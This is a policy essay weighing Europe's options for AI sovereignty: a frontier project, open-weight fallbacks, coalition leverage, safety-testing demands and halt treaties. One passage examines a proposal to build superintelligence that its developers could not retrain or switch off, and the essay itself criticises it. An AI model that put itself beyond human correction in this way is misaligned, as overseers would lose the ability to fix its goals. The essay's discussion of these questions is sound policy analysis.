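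Leicht's answer is for the coalition to threaten to withhold ASML's machines and other supplies that Nvidia depends on if Washington cuts off chip sales. Nvidia has more influence in the White House than Anthropic does. The coalition would be asking only for sales to continue, which Washington could accept without giving up much, so this is a better use of ASML than most. But ASML still needs light sources from San Diego, and Leicht admits that no clever AI policy would protect Europe against retaliation in defence or trade. The threat would also use up leverage that Europe might need for something else.

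He also hopes that Americans would expect the project to fail and leave it alone until the chips were installed. That might work at first, but the project would be in most danger just as it began to succeed, when it would need more chips to keep up.

Leicht nevertheless calls a frontier model the only strategy that could make Europe certain of not being at another country's mercy. Every other strategy is a bet that Washington will be reliable enough, that models will become cheap and interchangeable, or that developers behind the frontier will keep up. A finished frontier model would provide that certainty, but trying to build one is also a very expensive bet. Leicht expects the project not to happen because no treasury would pay its share of a speculative venture with no clear way to earn the money back.

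The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, worries that this reasoning will persuade governments to do nothing. He proposes that the coalition first use its members' chokepoints to bargain for access, and build a model only if that fails. Washington could break up the coalition in either case by offering its members separate deals, though trying to bargain would cost far less than trying to build a model. But at Leicht's rate, a year spent finding out whether bargaining works would add another $200 billion to the price of the model.

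### What Europe is building instead

Mistral is in a much stronger position than it was in June. It has raised €3 billion, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reports that Mistral released its latest model, ML4, at the end of October. Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) reports that Mistral had said ML4 would be the strongest open-weight model from outside China. If that is still true, ML4 is between three and six months behind the best closed models on sale, because the best Chinese open models are three months behind them and the best American open models are six months behind.

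Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, reports that Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year, and that its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, thinks Europe will be left with "leftovers" if it stops building frontier models. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen thinks Europe has more to gain from using such models than from building them. Mensch has a commercial interest in the matter, but he is right that the owner of a closed model can retire a version that its customers rely on.

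In February, the funding, location and leadership of the EU's frontier AI initiative were undecided, according to Bertuzzi's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (2026). On 2 December, the Commission and seven countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, launched it as the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, initial funding is over €1 billion and work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

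EFAI is far too small to train a frontier model by current methods. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that it will get 100 million hours of chip time a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. Leicht's project would have more than 260 times as many. But EFAI is a non-profit research laboratory for studying new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. Germany's innovation agency SPRIND has a similar €125 million programme (TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026)), which aims to skip the current race in language models.

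The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI Initiative* argues that a laboratory free from commercial pressure could try ideas that profit-seeking companies neglect. Leicht considers such research worthwhile but unlikely to succeed, because companies with far more compute would probably find a better method first. Even if it succeeded, EFAI would not protect Europe from a cut-off in the next few years.

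The Commission also ran a competition in 2026 for one project to train a large European model. *Comissão Europeia lança Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, from the Portuguese science funder FCT, says the model must have at least 400 billion parameters and the winner gets up to 2.5 per cent of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year. FCT considers this capacity comparable to what the most advanced developers use, which is hard to believe because Europe's largest AI supercomputer draws about a fifteenth of the power of the largest American one.

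European-built computers still need American chips. The French state-owned company Bull is building a €388 million AI supercomputer in Finland with chips from the American company AMD, according to *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### What a weaker model is good for

A hospital or ministry can adapt an open-weight model to its own work by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples of that work. This is much cheaper than training a model from scratch. Nobody abroad can withdraw the adapted copy, and a hospital's patient records never have to leave the building. Fine-tuning also keeps people in Europe who know how to train and run large models and would be hard to find in an emergency.

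A fallback also helps in negotiations. A country that would lose a tenth of its output without American models can refuse more American demands than one that would lose half.

In *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, Barczentewicz describes using small Chinese models in a legal research system he is developing. He expected that GLM 5.2, a larger Chinese model, could handle most of the tasks he gives American models, with more guidance and checking. But he still uses frontier models to write the system's code and test the smaller models. Getting good results from a weaker model also takes expert time, which can cost more than the cheaper model saves. After a cut-off from frontier models, systems like this would keep running but become harder to improve.

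Many of the open-weight models Europe could fall back on are Chinese, and Europe can't count on new ones being released. Europe 2031 describes a scenario in which this fallback disappears because Washington and Beijing ban the publication of frontier weights. Europe would still have the copies it had already downloaded, though they would become outdated, and the ban wouldn't bind Mistral. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht suggests that European allies keep a developer like Mistral going as a joint fallback.

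He is much less keen on building a national "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders. He argues that a follower doing all its own research would cost nearly as much as a frontier laboratory and never have the best product to sell, while one that copies the leaders would fail once they hide their work. He adds that a follower is no use if the US government withholds the models that matter, and unnecessary if it doesn't, because Europe can then import better ones.

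This leaves out the case that Europe has actually experienced, the brief loss of a model on general sale. Most users managed with an older American model in June, but if they had lost that too, a European follower would have been very useful. Leicht supports followers as ordinary economic policy, but he worries that governments will protect them by making everyone else use them. He jokes that French civil servants spend the first five minutes of meetings failing to log into a domestic substitute for Zoom, then pick up the phone. A follower can also give ministers an excuse to put off harder decisions, because it always seems to be making progress.

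### Cost, time, protection and the race

| | Allied frontier project | Models behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $500–600 billion over four years | About €4.5 billion for Mistral's latest round, EFAI, the Finnish supercomputer and SPRIND's programme together |
| Time | About two years from launch to a frontier model, if things go well | Available now |
| Protection from a cut-off | Very strong if it succeeds, little before then | Ordinary services keep running, but restricted models have no substitute |
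| Contribution to the race | Another competitor near the front | Little at the front, but published weights spread dangerous capabilities |

The smaller efforts cost about 1 per cent as much as the project. They offer some protection from the first day, though not the same protection as the project. If the project began in early 2027, it would have a frontier model in 2029 at the earliest, well after the EU envoy's deadline for catching up.

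The project would also do more to speed up the race, because it would be a new competitor near the front and Leicht's budget has no separate item for safety. EFAI is too small to have much direct effect, but announcements can still intensify the race. At the Paris conference where EFAI was launched, President Macron said that Europe can and wants to "win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

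### Putting the leader on a clock

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Tom Reed suggested that Washington might welcome a European open-weight model as an alternative to Chinese ones. Leicht doubted it, arguing that if a European developer always published a model four months behind the frontier, the United States would be "on a clock", with four months to prepare for each dangerous new capability before terrorists and hostile states had it too. American companies would also have only four months to sell each advance before a free alternative arrived.

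Chinese developers already publish models that anyone can download, and their best is three months behind the frontier. While that continues, a European model that trails the best Chinese one gives attackers little they don't already have. The objection that a European model would help attackers becomes much stronger if China stops publishing, because the European model could then be the most dangerous one available to everybody.

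The argument for publishing is that each supplier has less power when there are several. A company can't charge as much or impose such harsh terms if its customers can switch to a slightly older model. A small group that controls one company's best system also has less of an advantage if others have something similar. This is a good reply to the fear of domination by a company or government, but not to the fear of biological weapons, because another supplier also helps attackers.

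But Europe can own a model without publishing it. Mistral could release its safer models and keep one with dangerous abilities on secure European servers, where allied governments and vetted companies could use it. Europe would still have its fallback, and American developers would still have a competitor. Mistral would lose some customers who want to hold the weights themselves, and it would have to protect the weights from theft.

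### Would European-only rules weaken defenders?

In Europe 2031, the public bodies that pay ransoms are those that a European-only rule has left with weaker defences. The danger is real because, as Barczentewicz points out, an attacker needs to find only one hole, while a defender has to secure the whole system. Defenders therefore need better tools than attackers have. Open-weight models are about half a year behind the best closed model in cybersecurity, so defenders who use the closed model have that long to repair flaws before criminals can find them with a downloaded one. Defenders lose this time if a rule bars them from using the closed model.

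However, the scenario makes the rule look worse than it needs to be. Anyone, including the defenders, could download the criminals' model. If the rule had required Europeans only to control the servers, not to train the model, a public body could have used the same Chinese model to look for flaws in its own systems. It would have had no head start on the criminals, which is worse than being six months ahead but much better than relying on a weaker model.

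The real proposal closest to the rules in Europe 2031 is the top security level in the Cloud and AI Development Act. Barczentewicz thinks this level would in effect shut out American-owned providers. The act allows exceptions where buyers have no reasonable alternative, but they may first have to hold a tender and fail to find a supplier. The proposed rules are therefore narrower than those in Europe 2031, but they would apply to defence and intelligence, where a few months' lead matters most.

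Allowing American models doesn't guarantee that Europe will get them. ENISA waited until September for Mythos 5, although no European-only rule blocked access. A better rule would require essential services to run on systems that Europeans control, but let defenders test copies of the software with whichever model finds the most flaws. Losing access to American models would then slow the search for flaws without stopping the services.

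## Choosing partners and deciding what to demand

Suppose the Dutch government promises Washington five years of uninterrupted deliveries from ASML. If it asks for early access to new American models in return, American companies get their chips and a customer, and the race speeds up. If it asks for outside testing of each model before release, the companies still get their chips, but independent experts check what they build. If it asks for a halt to superintelligence development, many of the chips lose their purpose, and Washington will probably refuse.

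American companies would have to give up much more to meet some of these demands than others. They would lose very little by granting ordinary access, since that means selling to willing customers. Testing would take time and expose some of their secrets. A halt would deny them what they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to get. Europe might be able to use its own assets to bargain for access, but it has little hope of securing testing or a halt without partners.

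### Access on equal terms

In his article for Forethought, Davidson proposes a two-stage plan for middle powers. In the first stage, they keep as much economic and military strength as they can while AI advances, mostly by insisting on access to the newest models on the same commercial terms as American companies and on comparable access for their armed forces.

The military half is much harder to get. A company gains by selling the same office assistant in Lyon and Chicago, but a government gains less by sharing its best hacking tool. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) expects security agencies to push for tight limits on the strongest systems if progress is fast and the leaders stay well ahead. Allied governments might then get their own tier of access, while the public would get much less. Anthropic extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen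 partner countries less than two weeks before the American order of June.

Davidson suggests that middle powers, besides hosting data centres and investing in the developers, adopt American AI widely, so that losing them as customers would hurt, and support American foreign policy, so that Washington benefits from keeping them strong. Washington already offers a similar bargain through the Pax Silica alliance, which Leicht describes in *Forging a Pax Silica* as an exchange of American software and AI infrastructure for allied chipmaking, minerals and advanced production. All these contributions give American companies money, supplies or political support, so a deal that secures only access in return will usually speed up AI development.

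If Washington refuses, Davidson wants middle powers to be ready to turn to China, the only other country with frontier AI. They would stop supplying the United States with chips and chipmaking equipment, sell to China instead, and withdraw their diplomatic and military support. He admits that this is far outside what politicians would consider today.

The threat to turn to China would require ASML to break American laws, and it has other problems. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan hold some of the most valuable assets, but they rely on American forces for protection, partly against China, so their threats to change sides would be the least believable. Europe could also lose access to restricted models if it prepared to turn to China, since American security standards cover ties to Chinese companies. It seems more useful for Europe to keep running Chinese open-weight models and talking to Beijing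 about safety, which gives it some alternative without a promise to defect.

For a later stage, Davidson suggests "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access after building superintelligence. The threat is meant to hold Washington to its promise once it no longer needs allied chips. But the United States would have to leave its most valuable infrastructure open to foreign attack, and a false alarm could start a war.

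Caffarra (2026), a competition economist, rejects the whole approach in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*. She criticizes a newer proposal by Leicht for joint ventures between European manufacturers and American AI companies. Leicht argues that once factories and models depend on each other, neither side can cheat the other. Caffarra asks who will control the combined system, and expects Europe's dependence to spread from cloud services to manufacturing. Control probably depends on which side is easier to replace. A carmaker will keep most of the value of its data if it can switch AI models in a month, but not if it has rebuilt its production line around a single model.

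### Safety terms and Davidson's second stage

Europe could make quite modest safety demands, such as asking developers to report serious incidents, let a public institute test new models before release, and publish the "model spec", which sets out how a model should behave. Davidson wants middle powers to start now by asking to see the specs of powerful AI systems that the US government uses and by arguing that military AI should obey international law.

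Partners for AI testing already exist. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Britain plans to cooperate with France, Germany and Canada, among others, and that its AI Security Institute has attracted interest abroad. Developers have a reason to cooperate with testers, because good testers find faults they want to fix. Testing would hardly slow the race, but it could make the leading developers more careful.

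Davidson's second stage is a much more ambitious fallback in case the United States (or China) is on course to dominate everyone else. Middle powers would first demand a pause, which he thinks Washington may refuse. They would then demand that superintelligence be built to refuse any order to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. America's economy could still outgrow everyone else's, but people elsewhere could be rich and live without American interference. A stronger version would also make the AI guarantee other countries equal access to the newest models.

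In the optimistic case, Washington gives up very little, because it has no great wish to conquer its allies. In return, it gets their cooperation and removes their reason to threaten its data centres.

Davidson himself doubts that anyone could make this binding. The United States would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one, change the law or send soldiers to destroy the data centres. It would in effect permanently hand military and political power to an AI, which he says might "seem insane" to Americans. Checking the arrangement would be just as hard. Inspectors would have to know whether people and other AI systems could still overpower the model, which they could not learn just by examining how the developer had trained it. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. He thinks the realistic path is a gradual handover with no clear moment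 after which humans could no longer take back control.

Even if the binding version worked and protected Europe from American domination, nobody could correct a mistake that developers had made in the AI's goals. A government that worries about losing control of AI should therefore not want this guarantee. A rule that Washington could reverse would be safer and would still have some value, because engineers would have to retrain the model before Washington could use it against an ally, and some might refuse or warn others.

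### Demanding a halt

A few groups want middle powers to use their leverage to stop the development of superintelligence, at least for now. Roussel and colleagues quote an October 2025 public statement calling for a prohibition until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely.

The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI propose that middle powers start a coalition without the superpowers. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outside country continued dangerous research, the members would raise the penalties together, from tighter export controls to sanctions and finally economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. The members would agree on the triggers in advance, so that every country knew what would follow and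 no member faced retaliation alone. As the coalition grew, staying outside would do a country more harm, until each superpower was better off joining than being the last one left out.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Europe and its usual partners could reach the first threshold by themselves, but not the second. The EU, Britain, Norway, Canada, Japan and South Korea have about 740 million people, or 9 per cent of the world's population. They would need India, or several countries the size of Brazil and Indonesia, and those governments may care more about getting AI than about stopping it.

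The plan also depends on timing. A superpower that expected superintelligence within two years might accept almost any economic loss to get it first. Washington could also offer each member a reason to leave. The plan's writers acknowledge that their first version doesn't deal with this, and suggest heavy penalties for leaving. They also think members would hold firm only if their leaders really believed that superintelligence threatened their countries' survival.

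The other well-known proposal starts with the superpowers. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, keeps large groups of AI chips in monitored buildings and restricts some research. People could go on using existing models. Members could impose sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, disrupt its work by force.

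The draft prohibits any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that limit. Mistral could keep selling its present models but probably could not train better ones, and an allied frontier project would be illegal. A European government that signed would be stopping Europe's own frontier development, which serves as its insurance, as well as American development.

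Scher and colleagues say that the political will for this doesn't exist. MIRI's *Summary* therefore suggests smaller steps first, beginning with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, followed by secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel Washington announced in September 2026 resembles one of these steps. Chatham House (2026) thinks coordination is nearly impossible under present conditions and advises states and companies to prepare for agreements they could reach after a crisis.

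Europe would use its leverage differently under each proposal. Conjecture and ControlAI need the Netherlands to defy Washington, which it is badly placed to do. Under the MIRI draft, Washington and Beijing would want ASML to track its machines and refuse sales to violators. The draft leaves room on its governing council for countries with specific leverage over AI development, so the Dutch might get a seat without threatening anyone. MIRI also argues that a halt could work without every country joining, provided its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to the cloud.

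### Leicht's case against outside pressure

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht argues that efforts to influence American AI development from abroad fail and hurt the people who make them. He thinks the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers is well made, but he doubts that the EU could enforce it if it became a real burden on developers, because they would ask the US administration for help. He is also unsure that the Code adds much to SB 53, a California law that already requires transparency from frontier developers. He suspects that most powerful decision-makers have never heard of the campaign for international "red lines" at the United Nations.

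His explanation is that foreign rules work best when few politicians are paying attention. Officials agree on the details, companies get used to complying, and by the time anyone objects, the rules are hard to remove. That is roughly how Europe's data protection law spread. AI is now too prominent for this to work, and he doesn't expect a Democratic administration to welcome European regulation either.

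Leicht argues that safety advocates lose credibility when they ask European governments to use their scarce influence over Washington for a global cause. American opponents can dismiss safety as a European import, and European ministers stop listening to the advocates on matters where they could help. He would rather see them work on defences against AI-enabled crime and terrorism, on the danger that AI moves income from European workers to American companies, and on keeping the wider world stable. He calls the Conjecture and ControlAI paper "admirably honest" about what a halt would take, but he thinks its strategy is all-or-nothing, and that no government would adopt it and every member would have good reason to abandon it.

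Franklin (2026) is more hopeful, though the essay doesn't address Leicht. Franklin wants middle powers to make safety rules binding on every developer that sells to them, and to work with China on preparing for accidents. Europe's quarrel with Washington might make Beijing more willing to listen. If China then accepted some safeguards, cautious American developers could argue that safety doesn't mean falling behind, and a later US administration might join. Franklin concedes that this takes "a heavy dose of hope". Washington and Beijing have since begun to talk about AI incidents, which supports the view that some cooperation was possible, but there is no sign that Europeans brought these talks about.

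Middle powers have had some success without threatening anyone. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* credits them with the first binding rules for frontier developers, the first AI safety institute and a research agenda, drawn up in Singapore, that brought Americans and Chinese together. The foundation expected to give out about $10 million for work on middle powers, including projects to build leverage and to use it to make AI safer. Leicht is one of the foundation's advisers, so although he may not support every project, he may be less opposed to this kind of work than his essay suggests.

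Two of his points look weaker now than they did in January. Safety sounds less foreign in America since Amodei called for a slower pace and several rival chief executives supported him, and it is hard to call a test a European import if American developers say they want it. He also complains that safety advocates hesitate to support European data centres and models for "the bad reason" that Europe might become another competitor. He is largely right about data centres that run American models, but the reason is a good one for an allied frontier laboratory, since a new competitor near the front can make the leader cut precautions.

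Leicht's argument is most convincing against burdensome demands, which a developer or the White House would fight. It is much weaker against demands that are easy to meet. Leicht also accepts that a Europe strong enough to look after its own interests might one day influence development again, so his advice is partly about what Europe should do first.

### What a coalition adds

After the June shutdown, Judith Dada of Europe 2031 outlined in The Economist which assets each ally holds. guywj repeats her list to argue for a coalition. The table adds Taiwan, which Davidson counts as a middle power, and a reason why each asset is weak on its own.

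| Country | What it holds | Why it is weak alone |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | They need American parts and fall under American law |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | The American company Micron makes it too |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and materials, robots | American toolmakers sell some similar equipment |
| Germany | Industrial data, and the mirrors in ASML's machines | Many companies own the data, and the mirrors matter only through ASML |
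| Canada and Norway | Energy | Other countries have it too |
| Britain | AI researchers and security testers | Developers can refuse to work with them |
| Taiwan | TSMC's chip factories | It relies on the United States for its defence |

Pooling helps with two of Dylan's three conditions for usable leverage. The United States could perhaps find other sources of memory or materials, but it would struggle to replace memory, materials and lithography all at once, and the loss would be larger than from any one of them.

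The remaining condition, withstanding retaliation, is harder to meet. If Washington put tariffs on Dutch goods, the other members could share the loss by compensating the Dutch. But nearly all the members rely on American military protection, so a threat to reduce it would hit most of them at once, and they would have nobody to share the loss with. France could resist best because it has its own nuclear weapons, which Davidson counts among the things middle powers should keep. Brookings opposes any use of supply positions as pressure because it expects this to provoke the confrontation that Europe wants to avoid.

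The coalition could also fail before anyone tests it. According to Brookings, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter in August 2026 warning that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a club of middle powers. It is unclear whether officials sent the letter, but Washington doesn't need it if it can offer each country something separately. Japan and South Korea joined Pax Silica before the EU did, and France at first opposed joining.

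Members also compete for the same supplies. Japan's Noetra project, which is building AI for robots, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's newest chips. European gigafactories will want chips too, and in a shortage each country would be tempted to please Washington to get them sooner.

Middle powers have a poor record of solidarity. Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance* argues that a united alliance would have considerable leverage, but notes that most American allies said nothing when the Trump administration put 50 per cent tariffs on Brazil over the trial of its former president.

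Brookings proposes rules that might hold together a coalition to build industrial AI. Members would get shared computing power, models and public contracts in proportion to their contributions, and would lose them if they stopped contributing. Major spending would need a large majority, so no single country could block it. Members could still work with American or Chinese companies, but could not divert shared assets to them. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had a company, a budget and customers with binding orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards without producing a rival to the hyperscalers. A joint testing institute with its own staff and budget would follow the Airbus model more closely than another declaration would.

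### Using the European market

The EU can also set conditions for selling to its 450 million people. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks. Signing the voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A company may follow European rules everywhere because a separate European version is expensive to make. This is known as the "Brussels effect".

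A shortage of compute weakens this lever, and US pressure can too. According to ECFR, President Trump has used the threat of chip export restrictions to make the EU water down its digital rules.

Market rules can affect how fast AI develops as well as how safe it is. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht notes that if large parts of the world regulated AI enough to slow its spread and reduce its revenue, investors would probably put less money into it. He presents this as a lever for countries that expect to lose from AI. Europe would give up much of the benefit of AI if it used this lever.

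Another approach uses the market to spread power among more companies. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) advises the EU to form a "credible countermodel" with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore, rather than copy the American or Chinese model. The partners would agree on common aims for AI policy, and the EU would combine moderate regulation with competition law and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest online platforms treat their rivals and users. CERRE wants AI to become an ordinary input that many firms supply.

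CERRE's approach addresses the power of companies, which deals for access tend to increase. It also asks Europe's partners for little that Washington would punish. But CERRE admits that AI may not become an ordinary input, and notes that no major European competition case in the digital sector had directly concerned AI. Having more suppliers would not help much in a cut-off if they were all American. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project behind the report, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its contents. They would hardly pay for stricter competition enforcement, but they might pay for lighter regulation.

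If Washington punished Europe for its rules, the EU could respond with its anti-coercion instrument, a 2023 law that allows tariffs, limits on services, exclusion from public contracts and other measures. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to force the EU or a member state to change a decision. A threat to withhold chips unless the EU weakened the AI Act could qualify. The order of June 2026 probably would not have qualified, because it was a security measure and came with no demands on Europe.

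Before the EU can use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, member states must agree that coercion has taken place. This takes a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Four countries with more than 35 per cent of the population can block it, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Germany, Italy and two others could therefore stop the process, and Washington could try to persuade them to do so by sparing their exports. The instrument would be a better deterrent if governments agreed in advance which threats they would treat as coercion.

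### One package, two offers

In a hypothetical example, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea make Washington and the American developers a joint offer covering five years. They promise steady deliveries of lithography machines, materials and memory. They also provide sites and electricity for 5 gigawatts of data centres, about a tenth of the world's current AI compute. Their public bodies buy €20 billion of American AI a year, about 1 per cent of public procurement in the EU alone, by Brookings' figure.

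In the first version, the four countries ask only for access on equal terms. American companies gain compute and revenue, Washington gains reliable suppliers, and the four countries gain access for as long as Washington allows it. Development speeds up. The American lead over China may grow, which would give American developers more room for caution, but the deal doesn't require them to be cautious. China may also respond by trying harder to catch up.

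In the second version the package is the same, but the developers must also publish their model specs, report serious incidents and give a joint institute 30 days to test each frontier model before they release it or use it widely in their own research. The four countries open the sites in stages, each after the developers have met these terms. People outside the coalition now gain as well, because faults found in testing don't reach them.

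The second offer would still speed up development compared with no deal. Training could continue during the tests, so the 30 days would mostly delay sales. They would also delay the use of new models in AI research, which could matter more if that research is moving fast. A Chinese developer that skipped the tests would save a month, a third of its current lag behind the American models on sale. The four countries could reduce this advantage by requiring the same tests for every model their public bodies buy. Limiting the sites to inference would do little to slow the race, since a company could move inference from Virginia to Europe and use the freed chips for training.

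Members also have different reasons to leave each version of the coalition. Washington can break up the first by rewarding countries one at a time, since it can give access to Japan and refuse it to Germany. Testing makes a model safer for everyone, so a country that leaves the second coalition still benefits from the tests that the others insist on.

But a developer pays about the same for a test whether one country asks for it or ten. Suppose each country's share of the package is worth 10 to the American side and the tests cost it 15. None of the four countries could get the tests alone, but any two could, so Washington would have to win over three of them to avoid the tests. A demand for a halt that cost the American side 200 would fail even if all four countries held together.

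The coalition can make leaving less attractive by sharing detailed test results and early warnings only with members. It also has to hold some sites back, because if the four countries deliver them all in the first year, they will have little left to offer when a developer asks to skip a test in the third year.

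## Deciding under uncertainty and spotting mistakes early

European governments have to choose sites, partners and demands before they know how AI will develop. Kaltheuner points out that they can dismiss a real danger or commit themselves to fighting one that isn't real. Europe 2031 covers only the first mistake. The second could mean spending billions because of what she calls a "live hypothesis".

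The second mistake, buying protection that wasn't needed, is also harder to notice than ignoring a real danger, which becomes obvious the day access stops. If ten years pass without a cut-off, the government may never learn whether the protection worked or nobody ever considered a cut-off.

In *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, a July 2026 debate hosted by Jahangir (2026), Kaltheuner and Maximilian Negele, who co-wrote Europe 2031, agreed that governments should plan for several futures. Negele said he had been urging policymakers to make contingency plans even for unlikely ones. They disagreed about whether building a huge number of data centres would be useful in most of those futures.

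### Five futures and twenty options

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has tried to find policies that would help Europe however AI develops. It uses five futures:

- In "plateau", progress slows, open-weight models spread and Europe closes the gap in capability.
- In "big AI", progress continues at its present pace, but only a few companies can afford to take part.
- In "arms race", the United States and China make AI a main field of their rivalry, tighten export controls and put speed before safety.
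- In "diplomacy", a serious incident or strong evidence of catastrophic risk leads governments to negotiate safety standards, inspections and perhaps a pause.
- In "takeoff", AI systems fully automate AI research and improve faster than people can follow.

CFG's staff began with more than forty policies. Seven staff members independently scored each policy for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, judged how it would do in each future, and chose their ten favourites. CFG kept the twenty policies that did well across the futures, and flagged a policy as potentially controversial if at least three people saw serious risks in particular futures or thought its value depended heavily on which future occurred.

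Seven of the twenty bear directly on leverage. The table gives CFG's ratings, slightly shortened.

| Option | Plateau | Big AI | Arms race | Diplomacy | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect and use Europe's position in chipmaking | Keeps options open | Most valuable | Most valuable | Important | Useful |
| Make European industry essential to AI companies | Useful | Most valuable | Important | Helps in negotiations | Less relevant |
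| Form partnerships with other middle powers | Valuable | Critical | Essential | Important | Moderate |
| Depend less on others for energy, materials and security | Valuable | Essential | Critical | Valuable | Important |
| Create special zones for data centres | Valuable | Essential | Critical | Important | Critical |
| Build tools for checking international AI agreements | Less in demand | Moderate | Essential | Essential | Important |
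| Found a "CERN for AI", a joint research institution | Valuable | Important | Critical | Critical | Highly valuable |

The special zones do well partly because they require little commitment from governments. A government would approve sites in advance, such as old coal plants with strong grid connections, and private companies would decide whether to build there.

But CFG doesn't rate any of these seven options as harmful in any future. It rates how useful each option would be once a future has arrived, not whether the option makes that future more likely. A cluster of new data centres could be critical in an arms race and also help to start one. CFG acknowledges that today's policies shape which futures are possible, but the ratings don't reflect this.

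CFG also warns governments against picking single items from its list. For example, it thinks Europe's chip leverage won't be credible while Europe depends on others for energy. This is close to Dylan's condition that a country must be able to withstand retaliation. Yet CFG gives reducing such dependencies its lowest score for political feasibility and its highest for difficulty. If chip leverage works only alongside a policy that governments will probably fail to carry out, CFG rates chip leverage too generously. CFG concedes that its method doesn't capture how the options depend on one another.

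The five futures also leave out a financial crash, which Kaltheuner considers a real possibility. She expects large American technology companies to survive one more easily than European start-ups would, so a crash wouldn't end Europe's dependence. But it could leave a host country with half-finished sites and power lines that nobody needs.

### A report before the commitment

Negele and colleagues proposed in December 2025 that the EU study the problem thoroughly before committing to far-reaching policies. They want the Commission President to ask a senior political figure with technical credibility for an "AGI Preparedness Report", modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness and ideally finished within six months. The report would cover how Europe can gain economically from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its institutions and societies can prepare for rapid change, and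 how it can support international stability. It would also assign each action to the EU or to national governments.

Their main reason is that mistakes would be expensive. Spending hundreds of billions of euros on data centres might seem essential now but prove wasteful if the technology changed, and Europe may have time for only a few attempts. One objection is that reports are easy to ignore. A year after Draghi's report, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of its 383 recommendations. Negele and colleagues reply that the report still changed how European institutions discuss and measure competitiveness.

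Negele and Juijn led that work, and six months later they helped write Europe 2031, which calls for investment unprecedented in peacetime. They may have concluded that time had run out, but their earlier warning about premature spending also applies to this proposal.

Parts of such a report now exist. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises advice from more than 100 experts, who want a clear assessment of Europe's leverage and a strategy for using it. The findings are not official policy. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, which no EU institution commissioned, prioritises guaranteed access to foreign models because a European frontier project would cost so much. The industrial AI envoy's November blueprint has more official standing. It names six priority sectors and makes proposals on taxation and the welfare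 state, according to Gaveas's *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας* (2026).

Another six months of study would use up a third to a half of the 12 to 18 months that the envoy thinks Europe has. But governments could speed up permits and hire technical experts in the meantime, since they would need both under almost any plan.

### When a programme is worth its cost

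A simple formula helps to show what a government has to believe before it builds. The programme is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C* + *r* × *D*

- *p* is the chance of a damaging cut-off during the programme's life.
- *q* is the chance that the leverage prevents it.
- *L* is the loss that a cut-off would cause.
- *C* is what the programme costs, including concessions and environmental damage.
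- *r* is how much the programme adds to the chance of an AI disaster, by speeding up the race or making developers less careful.
- *D* is how bad that disaster would be.

The numbers below are illustrative. If *p* is 0.3, *q* is 0.4, *L* is 100 and *C* is 5, the expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.4 × 100, or 12. Subtracting the cost of 5 leaves 7, so the programme is worthwhile as long as *r* × *D* stays below 7. The next table changes one number at a time.

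| Change | Expected benefit | Cost | Largest acceptable *r* × *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| *C* is 10 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| *L* is 40 | 4.8 | 5 | None |
| *p* is 0.1 | 4 | 5 | None |
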